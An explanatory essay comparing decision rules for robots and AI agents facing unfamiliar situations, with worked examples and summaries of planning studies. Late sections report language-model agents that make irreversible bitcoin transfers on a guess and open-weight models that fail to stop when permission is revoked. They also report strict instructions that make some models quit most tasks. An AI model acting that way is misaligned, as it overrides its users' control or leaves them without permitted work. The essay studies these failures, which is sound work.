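In the second scenario, avoiding mud made the path more than 60% longer. In the third, the robot with the uniform prior avoided all the mud and still took a slightly shorter path than the comparison method. Caution can therefore lengthen a path substantially or not at all.

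The designer's list of possible payoffs largely determined how the robot treated terrain it knew nothing about, which is why averaging worked for mud but failed in the lava example. The lava values were symmetrical around 0, so they average 0. The four values for mud average −0.5, and the demonstrations had already put asphalt at 1, the top of the range, so an unseen terrain could at best equal it.

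Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have created a different problem, because the robot with the uniform prior would have given both mud and grass a payoff of −2 and had no reason to prefer grass. Entropy also depends only on the probabilities, not on how much is at stake, so it would be the same if the lowest payoff were −2,000.

The simulator gave the robot the correct label for every terrain, including mud. So the experiment tested how the robot handled a terrain it could identify but whose payoff it did not know, which is easier than handling a percept it cannot identify. With a real camera, the robot might have mistaken wet mud for asphalt and used the payoff for asphalt.

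### When the unfamiliar thing is good

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one before, because maximin ignores the best case. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) added such questions and tested the result on small grids where new kinds of terrain kept appearing. Four of the planners scored each square cautiously. Two used the lowest reward in a sample of 10 or 100 reward functions, and the other two used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance.

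Subtracting the variance once gave the best results, with little reward lost and little uncertainty about the reward. But while the robot was still unsure about the rewards, even this planner took very safe routes that earned much less. In one set of examples, robots using worst-case scores or the heavy variance penalty stayed close to where they had started. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". A simulated human who knew the true reward function answered the questions, so the learning results are probably better than a real designer would get.

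A variance penalty takes gains into account, but its strength is hard to set. For the courier robot, at a *q* of 0.05, the variance is about 46 for crossing, 8.1 for creeping and 0 for waiting.

| Multiplier on the variance | Cross | Creep | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.74 | 6.16 | 0 | Cross |
| 0.04 | 5.90 | 5.84 | 0 | Cross |
| 0.1 | 3.14 | 5.35 | 0 | Creep |
| 1 | −38.23 | −1.96 | 0 | Wait |

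The right multiplier depends on the units. If the designer doubles every payoff, the averages double but the variances quadruple, so at a multiplier of 0.04 the robot switches from crossing to creeping, although nothing about the pavement has changed. This violates Milnor's linearity axiom. At a multiplier of 1, a certain loss of 1 unit would score better than creeping, which has a 95% chance of a payoff of at least 5. Liampas similarly warns that a large enough penalty could lead an agent to choose a harmful act because its result is certain.

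### Worst-case and averaged scores on new roads

The third experiment compared worst-case planning directly with averaging. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models to imitate an expert driver in one simulated town. Each model estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given plan. The models tend to agree on familiar roads, but on a new road one of them may rate a plan that leads off the road as likely.

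The planner combines the models' scores for each plan, takes into account whether the plan reaches the goal, and chooses the plan with the highest result. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the models' scores, averaged scoring uses their mean, and best-case scoring uses the highest. A single-model planner uses only one model's score. The tests included oddly angled turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town. Filos and colleagues counted a run as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation. The figures after ± are standard errors.

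| Scoring | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 87.1% ± 14.2 | 87.5% ± 13.2 | 42.0% ± 6.3 | 62.7% ± 5.2 |
| Average | 84.3% ± 14.2 | 97.5% ± 7.9 | 38.0% ± 6.3 | 64.5% ± 23.3 |
| Best case | 68.6% ± 9.0 | 75.0% ± 0.0 | 6.0% ± 9.7 | 50.9% ± 20.6 |
| Single model | 74.3% ± 11.3 | 70.0% ± 10.5 | 20.0% ± 9.4 | 47.1% ± 14.5 |

These results give no clear reason to prefer worst-case scoring to averaging. Each did better on two of the four tests, and the differences between them were all small relative to the margin of error. Both had higher success rates than the other two methods on all four tests, though on abnormal turns and in the busy town those gaps were also within the margin of error. The strongest evidence for caution comes from roundabouts, where best-case scoring succeeded in only 6% of runs and even the most successful method failed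 in more than half.

The averaging rule was also more cautious than an ordinary average, because the planner averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods. This ranks plans by the geometric mean of their likelihoods, which is very low if any one model gives the plan a very low likelihood. Suppose three models give plan A likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, and all give plan B a likelihood of 0.3. An ordinary average ranks A higher, at 0.60 against 0.30. But A's geometric mean is only about 0.04, so averaging the logarithms ranks B higher, as worst-case scoring does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an ordinary average of the likelihoods would have performed.

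The scores measure how closely a plan resembles expert driving, regardless of how much damage a mistake would do, so they are also not payoffs in the usual sense. The test scenes contained new arrangements of roads rather than objects outside the car's known categories, so a planner that handles an unfamiliar roundabout may still fail when it meets a mattress in the road.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to real data from Yandex's self-driving cars. The models predicted where other vehicles would go over the next five seconds. They were trained on dry-weather driving in Moscow, and the final test covered Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including rain and snow. The cautious score was the models' mean score minus one standard deviation, instead of the strict worst case.

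The choice of score again made almost no difference. With five models of the simpler type, the average prediction error in the new cities was 1.303 with the cautious score and 1.299 with the plain average. A single model's error was 1.407, so using several models helped more than combining their scores cautiously.

The models' uncertainty barely distinguished the new cities from Moscow. Given one scene from Moscow and one from a new city, the models had about a 52% chance of being more uncertain about the new city, compared with 50% by chance. A robot that becomes cautious only when its uncertainty is high might therefore not become cautious in unfamiliar territory. Uncertainty was better at showing which predictions were likely to be wrong. When Malinin and colleagues replaced the same five models' predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, the area under the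 resulting error curve was 10.6. It would have been about 33 if they had replaced them in random order.

### When slowing down causes a collision

A later driving study found much larger differences between the rules. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, tested planners on jaywalkers and drivers who run red lights. The planners used a model that generates several predictions of what others might do. Each test had a score from 0 to 100, and an at-fault collision by the car reduced it to 0.

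In some scenes a pedestrian ran across the road, and the car had to slow down. In others the pedestrian walked slowly, and the car had to speed up slightly to get past first. If the car slowed down in those scenes, it would still be moving when the pedestrian reached its lane.

| Planner | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
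| Average of the costliest predictions | 68.3 | 100.0 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 79.4 |
| Expected cost with added dangerous predictions | 74.2 | 100.0 | 86.6 |

The first two columns are for scenes with no other traffic. Worst-case planning was by far the best with running pedestrians and by far the worst with slow ones, so its overall score was close to that of ordinary expected-cost planning. The act that looked cautious led to the collision, as it did with the tyre rolling towards the courier robot.

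The planner with the best overall score also minimised expected cost, but with altered probabilities. For each plan, it considered two normal predictions and eight generated to make a collision with that plan likely. In the tests with a single pedestrian, it scored 87.1 with this mixture, 79.6 with only normal predictions and 62.1 with only dangerous ones.

The 80% figure is a safety margin, since nobody thinks that 80% of road users are about to cause a crash. It may not suit other problems. If the courier's designer put 80% of the weight on a hole and the rest on an estimate of 0.05, *q* would be 0.81 and the robot would wait at every patch. In Zhao and Soatto's system, a model trained on traffic data helps keep the dangerous predictions realistic. A designer who knows little about unidentified patches has no comparable model of what they might be. The tests also used familiar objects,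 pedestrians and cars, that behaved in unusual ways.

### Asking a model about an unfamiliar object

Recent planners can get a probability for an object they have never encountered by asking a vision-language model. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, use this approach for a humanoid robot that can push obstacles aside. The planner estimates the chance *p* that the robot can move an object, then compares the cost of trying with the cost of going around:

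expected cost = cost of reaching the object + *p* × remaining cost if it moves + (1 − *p*) × cost of turning back and taking another route

Suppose it costs 5 units to reach the object, then 4 more to continue if it moves, or 20 more to turn back and go another way if it doesn't. Going around from the start costs 12. Trying to push the object then has the lower expected cost only if *p* is above about 0.81. This is the expected-utility rule with costs instead of payoffs.

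To estimate *p*, the system outlines the object in red and asks the vision-language model whether the robot can move it. It leaves out the object's name, which reduces the influence of a wrong label. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" gives a first estimate. A second model then corrects this estimate for the robot's abilities, using about 20,000 simulated pushes on around 400 kinds of object. The correction requires the object's weight, friction and material, which the system also estimates by querying the vision-language model.

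The correction shrinks as objects become less like those in the simulation, so for the strangest ones *p* comes almost entirely from the vision-language model, whose answers are also hardest to trust for those objects. Yoon and colleagues' formula accounts for the time lost if a push fails, but not for damage caused by pushing. A designer would have to add a term for damage before using the planner near gas cylinders, for example.

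Language can also help a robot choose a fallback without estimating any probability. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) starts with general descriptions of safe places, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone or "vacant road shoulders" for a car. The robot looks for places that match and, if a separate monitor raises an alarm, plans a path to one of them that avoids hazards such as a burning roof. This is more flexible than always stopping, but the description has to suit the emergency, since the Cruise taxi would still have dragged the pedestrian if it had been heading for a vacant road shoulder.

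### Four rules on one patch of lava

None of these experiments tests all four rules on the same unidentified percepts. They compare forms of expected utility, maximin and penalties for risk, but no planner chooses its acts by minimax regret or info-gap robustness. The earlier choice between a short route across two lava squares and a detour shows why adding those rules could matter. Suppose each lava square is worth anything from −10 to 10, and the designer's best guess is 0.

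| Rule | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with an average lava value of 0 | −6 | −10 | Short route |
| Maximin (lowest total) | −26 | −10 | Detour |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 16 | 24 | Short route |
| Info-gap robustness, with a requirement of −12 | Tolerates an error of 3 | Cannot fail | Detour |

Minimax regret sends the robot through the lava because the lava might be valuable. If each square is worth 10, taking the detour forgoes 24 units, which is more than the 16 the robot would lose by crossing if each square is worth −10. If the highest possible value of a lava square is below 6, minimax regret picks the detour. Maximin avoids the lava and so misses any reward there. Expected utility picks the detour when the average value of lava is below −2, and info-gap robustness switches to the short route if the requirement is between −10 and −6.

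## When should the agent look again or ask before it acts?

An agent can often find out more before it acts, as Berleant and Anderson recommended for the robot at the foot of a slope. Suppose the courier robot has a probe, such as a rod that it presses against the ground. The probe always identifies the patch, and using it subtracts 1 unit for time and battery. The robot then chooses the best act for what it finds, so the result is worth 9 on firm ground, 4 on soft ground and −1 at a hole.

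The expected utility of probing is 8.5 − 9.5*q*. At a *q* of 0.05 this is 8.025, against 7.74 for crossing at once. Without the cost it would be 9.025, so the robot should pay up to 1.285 for the probe. Decision theorists call this amount the value of information:

value of information = expected utility of choosing after the answer − expected utility of choosing now

When an answer would settle which state is true, its expected value equals the expected regret of the best act available now. Crossing has a regret of 3 on soft ground (probability 0.095) and 20 at a hole (probability 0.05), so its expected regret is 0.095 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.285.

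For an agent that maximises expected utility, the value of the information from looking again or asking is never negative, because the agent can always ignore it. The value is zero if no answer would change what the agent does. For example, a camera that can distinguish oil from paint has no value to a robot deciding whether to cross a stain if it would cross either one.

| Hazard chance *q* | Best act without the probe | Value of the probe |
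|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | Cross | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | Cross | 1.285 |
| 0.30 | Creep | 3.69 |
| 0.531 | Creep or wait | 4.45 |
| 0.90 | Wait | 0.95 |

If the penalty for probing is 1, the robot should probe when *q* is between about 0.036 and 0.895. After 60 clean patches, Laplace's formula gave an estimate for *q* of 1.6%, and the more sceptical prior gave 7.1%. Without a probe, the robot crossed on either estimate. With one available, it should still cross at once on the first estimate but probe on the second.

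The other rules give these results, with the same estimate and requirement as before.

| Rule | Best act without the probe | Score of that act | Score of probing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, *q* = 0.05 | Cross | 7.74 | 8.025 | Probe |
| Maximin (lowest payoff) | Wait | 0 | −1 | Wait |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | Creep | 6 | 1 | Probe |
| Info-gap robustness, *r* = 3 | Creep | 0.247 | 0.529 | Probe |

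Under maximin, the robot does not probe, because in the worst case there is a hole and it loses 1 unit to learn that it should wait. It would not probe even if the loss were a thousandth of a unit. People recommend maximin for its caution, yet here it prevents the robot from looking. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule mostly avoids this. If *q* lies between 0 and 0.6, probing has an expected utility of at least 2.8, so the robot probes instead of waiting.

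Minimax regret has the opposite fault of making the robot probe too readily. The regret from probing equals the utility lost by probing, whatever the patch is, so the robot would give up as much as 6 units to probe. Expected utility never justifies giving up more than 4.45 units here. A robot that follows minimax regret would also keep probing after 10,000 safe patches, because the calculation doesn't use the record of past patches.

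Real probes make mistakes, so suppose this one reads one hole in five as firm ground and is otherwise accurate. At a *q* of 0.05, the robot will cross a misread hole 1% of the time, for an average loss of 0.2 units. This lowers the value of the probe from 1.285 to 1.085, so it is still just worth using. If the probe misread more than about 28% of holes, the robot should cross without it. Under minimax regret, the robot still uses the faulty probe but creeps even when the reading is "firm", because this lowers its largest regret from 5 to 4.

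Looking also takes time. The dark patch might be a tyre rolling towards the robot, and if it is, it will hit the robot while the robot stands still to probe. With the earlier payoffs for that state, a 0.8% chance of a rolling tyre is enough to make crossing at once the better choice.

### Acts that can be undone

In the courier's table, waiting is final. Suppose instead that an operator will identify the patch from a photograph within a minute, and that the delay reduces the payoff by 1 unit. A robot that waits can then choose again, so waiting is worth 8.025, the same as probing. Crossing is still worth 7.74, because a robot that has fallen into a hole can't use the operator's answer.

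An act that can be undone gains value in this way whenever the agent may learn something that would change its decision. Economists call this gain option value, and its size depends on how likely the agent is to learn such a thing. If no answer comes, the robot can still cross a minute late, for 6.74, so waiting is better than crossing at once only if the chance of an answer is above about 78%.

Some movements can be undone as well. Suppose a creeping robot can feel the edge of a hole with its front wheels and back away, so that creeping into a hole loses 2 units instead of 6. The robot should then switch from crossing to creeping at a *q* of 0.118 instead of 0.146, and it should keep creeping until *q* reaches 0.773, including at values where it would otherwise have waited.

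### Learning by trying

An agent with no probe can sometimes learn about a new thing by experimenting with it. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) built a planner that does this in a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where an agent makes a pogo stick from materials it gets from trees. The planner has a list of acts, with the requirements and expected effects of each. When an act doesn't have its expected effect, the agent tries sequences of moves, favouring the failed act and any new acts, and sometimes walking up to the new object first. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a situation where its old plan works again, and loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 350 for reaching a situation where the goal is no longer possible. When it finds a sequence that works, it saves that sequence for later use.

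The novelty that took longest to learn was a rubber tree that gave rubber only if the agent placed a tap next to it from one square away. The best version of the planner needed about 28,500 steps on average, after which it succeeded in 95% of attempts. Two methods that retrained an existing agent never learned to get the rubber. When the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to fetch water, the fastest version of the planner took about 4,400 steps, compared with roughly 167,000 and 790,000 for the other two methods.

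An agent can take thousands of steps in this grid world because each attempt starts afresh. If it wastes the wood it needs, it loses 350 points and begins again, whereas a courier robot that falls into a hole remains stuck. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that each interaction is a much greater burden for real robots and leave that problem to later work.

Liu and colleagues list three ways a car can learn how to respond to an unfamiliar patch of tar. The car can ask a passenger what the black thing is and what to do about it, copy the car in front if that car drives over the patch without trouble, or learn by trial and error, which they call very dangerous while driving. Copying takes little effort but needs some care, since the car in front may be heavier or have better tyres.

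Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, had a simulated car experiment during the emergency. The car carries a network that has learned to reproduce images of streets without obstacles. The network reproduces unfamiliar scenes badly, so its error measures novelty. When the error is on course to exceed a threshold, the system takes over the throttle, brakes and steering for 30 time steps, or less than two seconds. At each step it measures how fast the error is rising and chooses the next action, exploring at first and then repeating what has worked best.

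In nine scenes with a stationary obstacle, the car avoided a collision in 71% of runs at 20 km/h and 69% at 30 km/h. Random actions avoided a collision in about a quarter of runs, and doing nothing always led to one. The comparison left out the obvious fallback of braking hard. At 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 km/h stops in about 2.2 metres, and the system detected obstacles from about 8 metres away on average. A fixed rule to brake would probably have done better than the method tested. The method also relies on familiar scenes being safe. Turning until the obstacle leaves the camera's view lowers the error, whatever the car is then driving towards.

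### A mentor for what cannot be tried

Some acts are too dangerous to try even once. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two untried acts. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it thinks both possibilities equally likely, none of the four decision rules favours either act. Trial and error doesn't help either, because the first mistake is permanent. Asking a mentor who knows the answer raises the agent's expected reward by half the difference between the two outcomes.

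Mentors are busy, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that asks when its caution may be making it miss something. The agent starts with a very large set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to everything the agent does, and gives each a probability that it updates by Bayes' rule. To choose an act, it takes the models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, *β*. It then finds the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models.

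Suppose the courier robot has three models of one kind of patch: always firm (90%), always soft (7%) and always a hole (3%). If *β* is 0.85, the robot considers only the first model and crosses. If *β* is 0.95, it considers the first two and creeps. If *β* is 0.98, it considers all three and waits. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, except that the evidence determines which possibilities belong in the range.

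Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor, letting the mentor act for it. It randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior according to its beliefs, then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers. A courier robot that would otherwise wait will often draw a world in which the ground is firm and the mentor crosses, so it will often defer. The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, the lowest reward it considers possible.

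Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and that the probability that it defers shrinks towards zero. They also proved that, for any event that a sufficiently simple computation can detect, a high enough *β* makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause that event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

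The proof of the third result uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as the event has never happened, no observation can tell the two models apart, so evidence never lowers the probability of the bad model relative to the true one. If *β* is high enough, the bad model stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or defers. The chance that this protection fails is at most

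(1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the probability that the agent gives the true model at the start and *c* is the starting probability of the bad model divided by *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, for example, keeping this bound at 1% requires a *β* of 0.9999999. Watching the mentor for a while first can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent starts to act.

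The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an act that earns 1 and an act that earns 0.5. The agent learns to favour the better act, however high *β* is.

Nobody can build this agent for a realistic environment, because updating beliefs over so many world-models takes far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only when the set of models is very simple. The guarantees about performance and deferring hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no figure for how long the agent takes to get there. The guarantees also require the true world to be among the models. Cohen and Hutter try to meet this requirement by using a set so large that it should include everything, but the size of that set is also what makes the computation infeasible.

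### How many questions does safety take?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the world-models with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an act is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent's score is the product of these chances, so small risks compound. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. Regret here means how far the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's.

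The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor for help less and less often over time, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, which means near-certain catastrophe where the mentor would have been safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct act, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate.

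The positive result needs two assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that the mentor's act in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|safety of the mentor's act here − safety here of the mentor's act there| ≤ *L* × distance between the two situations

The constant *L* limits how fast safety can change, and the agent doesn't need to know *L*. This assumption isn't enough alone, because the negative result holds even with it. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by standard methods.

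The algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learning method that keeps wrong acts rare. It proposes an act based on which policies in the class have agreed with the mentor so far, and occasionally asks a question at random to keep learning. The second part keeps any wrong act from being very dangerous. It makes the agent ask instead of acting if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the agent asked for help and the mentor chose the proposed act.

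If we ignore constants, logarithms and the spread of the situations, regret over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows in proportion to *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With one measurement and a million steps, these expressions give 0.01 for regret and questions at 10% of steps. With ten measurements, they give 0.52 and 72%. These figures are not forecasts, because they omit the constants. But a robot with a camera and a lidar has far more than ten measurements, so the guarantee would be of little use for it unless something first reduced them to the few that matter.

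In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. They proved that an agent can eventually earn nearly as much per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some acts are irreversible, no situation ever recurs exactly and nobody resets the agent. As the number of measurements grows, the bounds weaken in a similar way to those in the earlier result.

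Both papers rely on the agent noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a familiarity score of the kind used in open-set recognition could detect this. But such scores often miss unfamiliar things, as the Fi-ImageNet-1k test showed, and an agent that mistakes a new thing for a familiar one won't ask about it.

How the agent asks also affects safety. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks the mentor to act in its place. The mentor could instead watch and step in when something looks wrong, but Cohen and Hutter warn that a person might not recognise a dangerous sequence of acts that they would never carry out themselves. The courier robot is therefore safer asking "what would you do here?" than "may I cross?".

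### Setting the threshold from past cases

A working robot needs a threshold that its designers can calculate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model receives a description of the scene and proposes four next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each of the five.

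Confidences like these are often wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases:

1. The designers collect scenarios for which they know the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each scenario, they record 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model found the right answer unlikely.
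3. They choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 15%, and find the score that about 85% of the scenarios do not exceed.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus that score. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the score in the third step is 0.80, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 20%. If the plastic bowl gets 55% and the metal bowl 30%, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 75% and nothing else reaches 20%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl. As long as new scenarios come from the same source as the old ones, the right option will be among those kept at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's confidences are. A worse model leads to more questions. For tasks with several steps, the designers score each past case by the step at which the model was least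 confident in the right option, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. They set a target success rate of 75% and compared the system mainly with a simpler method, which adds up the model's uncorrected confidences until they reach a set total. They adjusted that total so that both methods would plan equally well.

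| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncorrected confidences | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Asking almost doubled the success rate, and the corrected threshold needed fewer questions. In a second test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often than the simpler method. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, the planner still met its target of 85% but asked in 86% of cases. Even in the better result on the sorting task, the planner asked at more than half of all steps, and a person looking after several robots could hardly keep up with that many questions.

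The guarantee gives limited protection against unidentified percepts. It assumes that the description of the scene is correct. If the vision system reports the metal bowl as plastic, the language model may be confident, in which case the robot won't ask. The 85% target is also an average over all scenarios, so if 5% of them contain an unidentified object, the robot could fail in every one of those and still meet the target. Designers could collect a separate set of past cases for unidentified objects, but the next such object may not resemble any of them.

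The threshold also doesn't account for how bad an error would be. The same failure rate applies to a misplaced block and a fire in the microwave, unless the designers set separate rates. A robot that used the value of information to decide when to ask would need much less doubt to ask about the bowl than about the block.

### Language-model agents that stop and ask

Software agents face the same choice when an instruction is ambiguous. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to send all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, and the transfer is irreversible. An agent without special instructions assumed the first address was the right one and sent the money.

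They tested 12 language models on 144 tasks of this kind, using simulated tools such as bank accounts and door locks. One version of the instructions allowed the agent to quit. A stricter version required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any act open to it, or if it needed more information to act safely. This resembles maximin, except that the agent was told not to quit if some other act was definitely safe, or if it could first learn more by safe means. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

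| Model | Safety, normal instructions | Safety, strict instructions | Helpfulness, normal instructions | Helpfulness, strict instructions | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
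| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Permission to quit raised safety by just 0.17, so most agents also needed to be told when to quit. The small loss of helpfulness is less impressive given that most models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with and the tasks were selected as likely to go wrong. An agent that quit 72% of the time would be of little use on ordinary tasks. GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet but quit far less often and scored much higher for helpfulness, which suggests that a more capable agent can often find a safe way to continue.

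Quitting also ended the task. If an agent finished by asking which bitcoin address to use, the test stopped before it got an answer, so the scores don't measure what it could have done with one. Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse tool and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and giving up.

An agent that asks has to pause the work that depends on the answer, carry on with the rest, and resume the paused work once the answer arrives. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested this with 350 simulated scenarios in which evidence changed, someone revoked permission or an order to stop arrived. Three open-weight models, each with three versions of the instructions, withdrew in at most 6% of the cases where they should have. None of them correctly resumed work when it could have, and only one of 3,150 runs matched the reference behaviour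 from start to finish. The test didn't include the strongest current models, which may do better, but a designer who uses an open-weight model shouldn't count on it to stop when the grounds for an act disappear.

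## When does caution stop the agent from doing its job?

An agent that always stops when in doubt may stop so often that it gets little done. Suppose a robot's detector checks 10,000 percepts a day, of which 5 are dangerous unknowns. The detector catches 4 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,995 percepts, or about 200. If the robot stops at every flag, it stops about 204 times a day, and all but 4 of those stops are needless.

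Let *c* be the loss from one stop and *H* the harm that a useful stop averts. Each day the stops cause a loss of 204*c* and avert harm of 4*H*, so they are worthwhile only if *H* is more than 51 times *c*. A robot should probably keep going if it risks only scuffing a wheel, but it should stop if it risks injuring somebody.

Under expected utility, the robot applies this test. One flag in 51 is correct, so it stops if *H*/51 is greater than *c*. Under maximin, it stops whenever *H* is greater than *c*, because the worst result of going on is then worse than a stop. The 200 false alarms don't affect the decision. Under minimax regret, stopping for something harmless has a regret of *c* and going on into danger has a regret of *H* − *c*, so the robot stops if *H* is more than twice *c*. This rule accounts for how bad the harm is, but not for how rarely a flag is correct.

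With info-gap robustness, the answer depends on the largest average loss per flag that the designer will accept. Stopping always meets this limit if it is at least *c*. If the limit is lower, stopping never meets it, so the robot can only go on, provided that *H*/51 is within the limit. The table shows the choices when a stop loses 1 unit.

| Rule | Harm of 1.5 | Harm of 10 | Harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
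| Expected utility | Go on | Go on | Stop |
| Maximin | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Minimax regret | Go on | Stop | Stop |
| Info-gap, average loss of at most 1 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Info-gap, average loss of at most 0.5 | Go on | Go on | Neither is good enough |

A designer who knows only that between 1% and 5% of flags are correct can use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The robot then stops if *H* is more than 20 times *c*.

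How much a better detector lowers the ratio depends on which error the engineers reduce. If the detector caught all five dangers and still flagged 2% of the rest, the ratio would fall from 51 to 41. If it still caught four but flagged only 0.2% of the rest, the ratio would fall to 6.

### The freezing robot problem

A robot in a crowd can stop even when it has not falsely flagged anything. Once its surroundings become complex enough, the planner rejects every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem.

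Suppose three people walk side by side towards the robot on a path 6 metres wide. Each is 60 centimetres wide, and their centres are 1, 3 and 5 metres from the left edge, so the gaps between them are 1.4 metres wide. If each person might drift sideways at up to half a metre per second, a gap could shrink by a metre every second. The robot is also 60 centimetres wide, so after 0.8 seconds it can no longer be sure of fitting through any particular gap. After 1.4 seconds, the areas where somebody might be cover the whole path. If the people are two seconds away, a planner that avoids all these areas will stop the robot.

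*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth of the blocked area an "uncertainty explosion". The planner has combined worst cases that cannot all happen at once, as the step-by-step calculation did with the red and blue patches. The three people take up only 1.8 of the 6 metres, so wherever they walk, at least one gap of more than a metre remains.

Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so more accurate predictions would do little to solve it. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person would go in its absence, it would find no way through a row of people walking with 40-centimetre gaps between them. The people would probably step aside a little, as they do for one another, but the planner doesn't account for this.

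One way to keep caution from stopping a robot is to predict its path and the paths of the people around it together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a probability distribution over possible paths for each person and for the robot. It then lowers the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close. In the most probable combinations, everyone gives way slightly, and the robot follows its own path from one of them.

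Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in 488 runs through real crowds. With about one person per square metre, an extended version of the method did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended method.

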